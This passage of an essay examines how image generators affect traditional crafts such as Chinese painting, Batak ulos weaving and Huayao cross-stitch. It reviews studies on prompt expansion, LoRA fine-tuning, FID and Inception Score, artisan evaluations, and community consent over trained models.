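Generating a picture, however accurate, doesn't give anyone practice with a brush, so the claim about skill doesn't depend on the pictures containing errors. Wu and colleagues point out that many Chinese painting techniques, including eighteen ways of applying colour in fine-brush work, are more about the process than any particular visual effect.

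Even so, a generator reduces skill only if it stops people who would otherwise have practised. Suppose that 1,000 people want a picture of plum blossom, and without a generator ten of them would try to paint one. If the generator satisfies half of those ten, painting loses five beginners. If it also makes 1% of the other 990 curious enough to try a class, painting gains about ten. At 0.1%, it gains about one. None of the studies above measured either effect.

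People who already have the skill may lose their motivation for another reason. *How generative AI shapes designers' cultural heritage revitalization intention* argues that when designs that merely assemble cultural elements win recognition, designers may begin to doubt the designs' authenticity and professional value. They may then become less willing to work on heritage. This problem comes from what clients and platforms reward, so it could affect even designers who never use AI.

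As in the lacquer workshop, a tool can also take over only part of a craft. The painter of the shepherd boy took ideas from AI but did all the brushwork himself. But he had learned to paint long before such tools existed, so his example doesn't show whether a beginner using them would reach his level.

Teachers have started to use generators in class. *Integrating AI-generated art styles into traditional illustration design teaching course* describes a course with projects on Dunhuang art and the classic Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*. A teacher could use a course like this to test what students learn about a tradition from generators, by randomly assigning half the class to plan plum paintings with a generator and half to plan them by hand, with equal time and the same instruction. A month later, all the students would answer questions about symbols, sort correct pictures from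 faulty ones and paint a branch without software. Painters would mark the results without knowing which students had used AI.

Testing students later, without software, could reverse the result. Suppose the AI group's work averages 8 out of 10 at the end of the course and the other group's averages 5, but on the later test the AI group averages 4 and the other group 6. The tool would then have improved the coursework while leaving its users less able to paint. It could also leave them better able to paint, if quick previews help them understand composition before they pick up a brush. We can't tell which happened from the finished coursework, or from the finding that AI makes student essays more alike, because similar essays may come from students who have learned a lot or very little.

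For physical skills, even a month may be too short, and a generator might mainly affect how many students are still practising long after the course ends.

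## Whether training on a tradition's own works repairs the loss

Many of the faults that experts find in generated pictures arise because developers never collected the relevant material or captioned it badly, so better material ought to help. People can put expert knowledge into the prompt, give the generator reference photographs, or fine-tune the model on a chosen set of works. Prompts and photographs affect only the picture being generated, whereas fine-tuning produces a changed model that its owner can use, copy or sell.

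### Better words and better pictures

*Culture-TRIP* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that writes the expert prompt automatically. The program looks up an unfamiliar item, such as the *hangari*, a Korean storage jar, adds visual details to the user's request, and has a language model refine the wording against cultural criteria. In a survey of 66 people from eight countries, pictures made this way matched their prompts better.

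A longer description helps only if it describes the right things and the image model can draw them. Johnson and colleagues prompted some of the generators they tested to draw the pallanguzhi, a south Indian board game, with a rustic table, a brass lamp and an air of nostalgia. Those details describe the setting but not how the game's rows of pits should look.

Photographs can show details that words leave vague. *ImageRAG* (2025) describes a method in which a vision-language model compares the generator's first image with the prompt, identifies what is missing and fetches pictures of it. The generator then uses those pictures to guide another attempt, without further training.

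In *SAVIER*, Thai, Khong and Le (2026) measured how much the words and the photographs each contribute. They wrote 50 prompts, each about one Vietnamese subject, such as a Cham tower or a water-puppet show. A language model drafted a short list of visible features for each subject, and a person checked the list. Software then scored every picture from 0 to 100 for how fully it showed those features, giving more weight to the important ones.

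| What the generator received | Stable Diffusion XL | Flux.1 dev |
|---|---|---|
| The user's prompt | 52.9 | 44.8 |
| A prompt expanded with cultural descriptions | 55.6 | 59.1 |
| The expanded prompt and photographs | 72.3 | 65.3 |
| Photographs and a prompt corrected after a first attempt | 69.6 | 67.3 |

Photographs accounted for most of the improvement in this score with Stable Diffusion XL, while the expanded prompt contributed more with Flux. Correcting the prompt after a first attempt made no clear difference with either generator.

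The expanded prompts also raised the relevance of Flux's pictures to China from 2.54 to 3.08 on a separate five-point scale, while their relevance to Vietnam stayed at 2.50. A description of a Vietnamese robe or roof may also fit a Chinese one, and Flux was probably trained on more pictures of Chinese ones.

The complete system scored lower than the expanded prompt alone on 8 of the 50 prompts with Stable Diffusion XL and on 10 with Flux. A communal house lost its roof, and a *phin*, the Vietnamese coffee filter, lost its drip. Thai and colleagues made only one picture per prompt in each condition. No people judged the results, so a weakness in the scoring software could have affected every row of the table.

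### Fine-tuning on a small collection

Fine-tuning goes deeper because it changes what the model has learned. A common method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the model's original numbers as they are and learns a small correction to them. If *W* is a grid of numbers in the model, then

new grid = *W* + *B* × *A*

where *B* is a tall, narrow grid and *A* a short, wide one. For a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 and strips 64 numbers wide, *B* and *A* together hold 128,000 numbers instead of a million. An ordinary gaming computer can therefore do the training, and the model has less room to memorise its examples.

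A model trained on a few hundred pictures can still memorise them or pick up their incidental features. *Enhancing Authorship Attribution with Synthetic Paintings* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on painters' works kept producing cropped figures even when the prompt asked for a full painting, probably because many of the training pictures were cropped. In *AI-Experiment* (2026), an art project, a model trained on a small set of one artist's uncaptioned images lost the ability to follow written requests. The team welcomed this, but it would be a problem for a weaver who wanted a particular motif.

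Training can also change too little. *Modest, artistic, and radical solutions to the environmental impact* (2026) outlines a small generator for Islamic art, and argues that the base model's bias towards photorealism and Western art would overwhelm the new patterns unless developers gave them extra weight. Finding the right balance takes trial and error. *Fanar 2.0* (2026) reports more than 60 training configurations for an Arabic AI system, in which the optimiser that often learned faster also produced less consistent images.

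### Eighty-eight pieces of ulos

Simanjuntak, Purba and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Cultural Heritage Textiles*, fine-tuned models to design new motifs for Batak ulos cloth. They consider the existing range of motifs narrow and say weavers need a long time to design more. They gathered 88 fragments of cloth patterns from three Batak groups (56 Toba, 24 Karo and 8 Simalungun). Rotating the images by up to 30 degrees, flipping them and changing their brightness produced 299 images. The additions contain no new motifs, and the rotations may have done harm, since the direction of a woven pattern matters on a loom.

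The models were Stable Diffusion v1.4 and Protogen x3.4, a derivative of Stable Diffusion that leans towards illustration. Both were several years old. Each model started each design from a real motif mixed with noise, instead of from pure noise. A setting called strength controlled the amount of noise and so how far the design could depart from the original motif. The researchers used strengths of 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85.

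They judged the results with two measures that both use Inception, a network that researchers trained to sort photographs into everyday categories. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a set of generated pictures with a set of real ones:

FID = ‖*μ*ᵣ − *μ*ᵍ‖² + Tr(*Σ*ᵣ + *Σ*ᵍ − 2(*Σ*ᵣ*Σ*ᵍ)^½)

Inception turns each picture into a list of numbers. Here *μ* is the average list for the real (r) or generated (g) pictures, *Σ* records how the numbers vary and how they vary together, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a grid. A score of zero means that the two sets have the same averages and the same variation. If each picture had only one number, the formula would shrink to

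FID = (difference between the averages)² + (difference between the spreads)²

where the spread is the standard deviation. Suppose real motifs average 10 with a spread of 3. A generator that averages 10 with a spread of 1 gets 0 + 4 = 4, and a generator that averages 13 with a spread of 3 gets 9 + 0 = 9. The better score goes to the generator that has lost two-thirds of the spread.

The Inception Score looks at the labels that the network gives to the generated pictures:

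Inception Score = exp(average difference between a picture's label probabilities and those of the whole set)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures this difference and is zero when the probabilities are identical. The score is *e*⁰ = 1, the minimum, if every picture gets the same probabilities, and 5 if the pictures fall clearly and evenly into five categories.

Protogen at the lowest strength had the best FID in the tests, 54.2, but its Inception Score was 1.13. By these measures, the designs closest to real ulos hardly differed from one another. Greater strength generally gave more variety but took the designs further from real cloth, which is a problem for a project that set out to widen the range of motifs.

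Simanjuntak and colleagues' training method also favoured closeness to the 299 training images. It added a penalty that grew with a design's distance from the nearest image, so an exact copy would have incurred none. FID can't detect copying either, because a full set of copies would get a perfect score of zero.

The figure of 1.13 may still exaggerate how alike the designs are. Inception's categories are objects such as dogs and teapots, so it may have no labels that distinguish one geometric band from another, and real ulos might not score much higher. Also, all the designs made at the best setting started from Karo motifs. The study's summary reports that Protogen's Inception Score was twice Stable Diffusion's, but that ratio comes from the training phase, and Stable Diffusion sometimes scored higher in the tests.

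Three experienced weavers then looked at the designs. They liked the balanced ones Protogen made at strengths of 0.65 to 0.75, and thought they could weave them. They objected to many of Stable Diffusion's, especially at 0.85, because the symmetry was broken or the pattern ran vertically, against the usual horizontal flow of ulos. One weaver explained that vertical patterns make it much harder to set up the loom and count threads, because they need extra warp spacers to keep the lengthwise threads apart. The study calls such designs "technically unweavable", but the weaver's explanation suggests that some would be very laborious rather than impossible to weave.

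The prompts probably contributed to the error. They specified a "symmetrical vertical layout" with "traditional vertical borders", and the study's conclusion describes a vertical layout as intrinsic to ulos. Unless the researchers and the weavers meant different things by "vertical", the models were following an instruction that any of the three weavers could have corrected.

The 30 members of the public, most of whom knew ulos at least moderately well, preferred Protogen's designs to Stable Diffusion's. The majority was 67% for changes to a motif's structure, 93% for changes to the colours and 97% for complex motifs. But they were choosing between two AI models, so their answers don't show how the designs compare with a weaver's.

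### What the embroiderers of Hunan saw

Yuan and colleagues asked practitioners more detailed questions about Huayao cross-stitch, which women of a small Yao group in Hunan sew onto their skirts. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL with LoRA on 152 images of patterns, which lowered the FID from 307 to 120. The FID between two halves of the real patterns was 119. Two sets of genuine work can therefore have an FID far above zero, so comparing the ulos designs' 54 with the embroidery's 120 doesn't show which project did better.

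Yuan and colleagues interpret the small difference between 120 and 119 as showing that the generated patterns fell within the natural range of the real ones. But the comparison is biased in the model's favor because the model had trained on the same images it was compared with. Ten artisans rated pictures of five animals, with 5 as the top mark, and found a weakness that the FID scores had not shown.

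| Quality | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of black and white | 0.74 | 4.56 |
| Small patterns nested inside large ones | 0.0 | 4.42 |
| Recognisable subject | 4.36 | 3.86 |
| Accurate symbols | close to 0 | 2.20 |

Fine-tuning transferred most of the style but did much less for the symbols. It even made the animals slightly harder to recognise.

The model scored lowest on symbols, and this matters more than its other marks because symbols are where the community allows the least change. Artisans allow great freedom in a skirt's main figures. One officially recognised inheritor of the craft said there was no such thing as a Huayao-style tiger, and that she now stitches the tigers she sees on television. The smaller filling patterns are more fixed. The eight-pointed flower stands for the Yao people, and a wedding skirt must carry a motif called the *dazi*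 flower.

Many of the artisans treated the pictures as sketches. One admired a pair of generated dragons but found their bodies too fat and the edges empty, and said she would fix both while stitching. Such changes take skill, and more skilled artisans were generally better able to use the pictures. Yet the inheritor who stitches tigers from television also asked, "what is there left for us to create?" Another artisan looked forward to machines that would weave the patterns directly. A hand-sewn skirt takes a year or two to make and costs about 20,000 yuan, while a machine-woven one costs about 800.

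### Using the model's own clichés as bad examples

In *SCoFT*, Liu, Schaldenbrand and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce both clichés and copying. For each of five countries (China, Korea, India, Mexico and Nigeria), they recruited at least five people who had lived there for at least five years. Each person contributed 20 to 30 pictures of traditional and modern life with handwritten captions, for a total of 150 to 200 pictures per country.

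Some of the pictures were the contributors' own photographs and others came from Google searches, so part of the remedy was choosing and describing pictures already on the web.

The training then used Stable Diffusion's mistakes. For each real photograph, the original model drew its own version with a similar layout, for example a dilapidated building in place of a well-kept one. The training penalty was

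max(0, distance to the real photograph − *λ* × distance to the original model's version + *m*)

where *λ* sets how much the bad example counts and *m* is a safety margin. The penalty falls as a new picture moves towards the photograph and away from the cliché. Software measured these distances on features such as objects and shapes instead of individual pixels, which also discourages exact copying.

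A further penalty discouraged the model from tying each caption to a single picture. The researchers used software to write several plainer captions for each photograph, then trained the model to respond to the detailed caption much as it did to the plain ones. With this penalty, pictures made from the same unfamiliar prompt differed from each other by about 20% more on average (0.379 against 0.317). This is the opposite of the ulos project's extra penalty, which pulled designs towards the nearest training image, so training on a small collection doesn't have to produce near copies.

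Fifty-one people with experience of the five countries ranked pictures from four versions of the model, with 1 as the best rank. For cultural representation, the average rank improved from 3.07 for the original to 1.84 for the full method. The version fine-tuned with only the penalty against copying was ranked less offensive than the original 63% of the time. Rankings only compare pictures, so the best-ranked one could still be inaccurate or offensive. An automatic score for how well pictures matched their prompts, by contrast, put the original model first.

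The study used an old version of Stable Diffusion and treated each country as one culture. A few dozen pictures from each of a handful of residents can correct a cliché about Nigeria, but they can't cover the weaving, carving and festivals of its many peoples.

### Projects closer to the makers

In all these studies, researchers chose the models and the tests. Some newer projects let tradition-holders make more of the decisions, but their evidence is mostly descriptive. At the Beyond Bias workshops, one embroiderer made images and videos from her own practice, so the material included local history she knew. Prasad and colleagues also let participants at a London workshop choose whether to share their data publicly and allow future models to train on it.

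*Artificial Intelligence and Indigenous (Self-)Representation* (Rauh, Pitman and De Berduccy, 2026) describes an image model that scholars, Indigenous artists and technologists developed together. It builds on Stable Diffusion, incorporates Indigenous design elements and runs offline, so artists don't have to send their designs to a company's server. The project gave Indigenous creators more control, but access to equipment and digital skills remained a problem, as did limits built into generative AI itself. The organisers of *AIAI* likewise say a better model would have to address data security and energy use as well as how the pictures look.

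In *The in-situ AI pattern merchant*, which presents another Huayao project, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) question the aim of producing accurate patterns. They argue that research on AI and heritage often treats a tradition as a static collection of objects. Their speculative project instead places AI within the embroiderers' living practice.

### What a collection leaves out

A collection records a tradition only up to the day somebody assembles it. In the 1970s, Huayao embroiderers took up a simplified style influenced by Han Chinese line drawings, and by the 1990s they had returned to the older, fuller patterns. A model trained only on skirts from the 1970s would have kept producing the simplified style after the community had dropped it. One inheritor recognised styles from different decades in the output, so the 152 images cover more than one period, but they can't include changes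 made after they were collected. One embroiderer said that a new pattern can last if many people start stitching it, and generating a pattern doesn't determine whether they will.

Retraining can bring a model up to date, but if embroiderers have copied patterns the model generated, the next training set will include some of those patterns. Someone who knows the craft would have to decide which skirts belong in it.

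Fine-tuning cannot replace the parts of a tradition's record that have been lost. Huayao families traditionally buried many skirts with the dead, so few old examples survive, and knowledge of what their patterns meant is also scarce.

Where people still know what a motif means, developers can include the meaning in training captions. If a caption said that the *dazi* flower belongs on a wedding skirt, a model might reliably put it there. The picture would be more accurate, but the flower matters at a wedding because the people there recognise and expect it, and the same is true of ulos at a Batak ceremony. A correct motif on a screen can't have that role unless somebody weaves it and the community accepts the cloth.

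Accuracy also makes consent more important. Perry, Boudiaf and colleagues point out in *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (2026) that agreeing to training doesn't give a community control of the resulting model. In one of their cases, 15 British choirs agreed to let developers train on their recordings for an exhibition, but the choirs don't decide who may adapt the model or what happens to it afterwards. In another, members of an artists' cooperative can withdraw work from a shared archive, but have no equivalent way to withdraw it from a model already trained on it.

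Embroiderers who help build an accurate model of their patterns would face the same problem. A factory that obtained a copy could use it to design 800-yuan skirts, and the embroiderers could not remove their patterns from the model.
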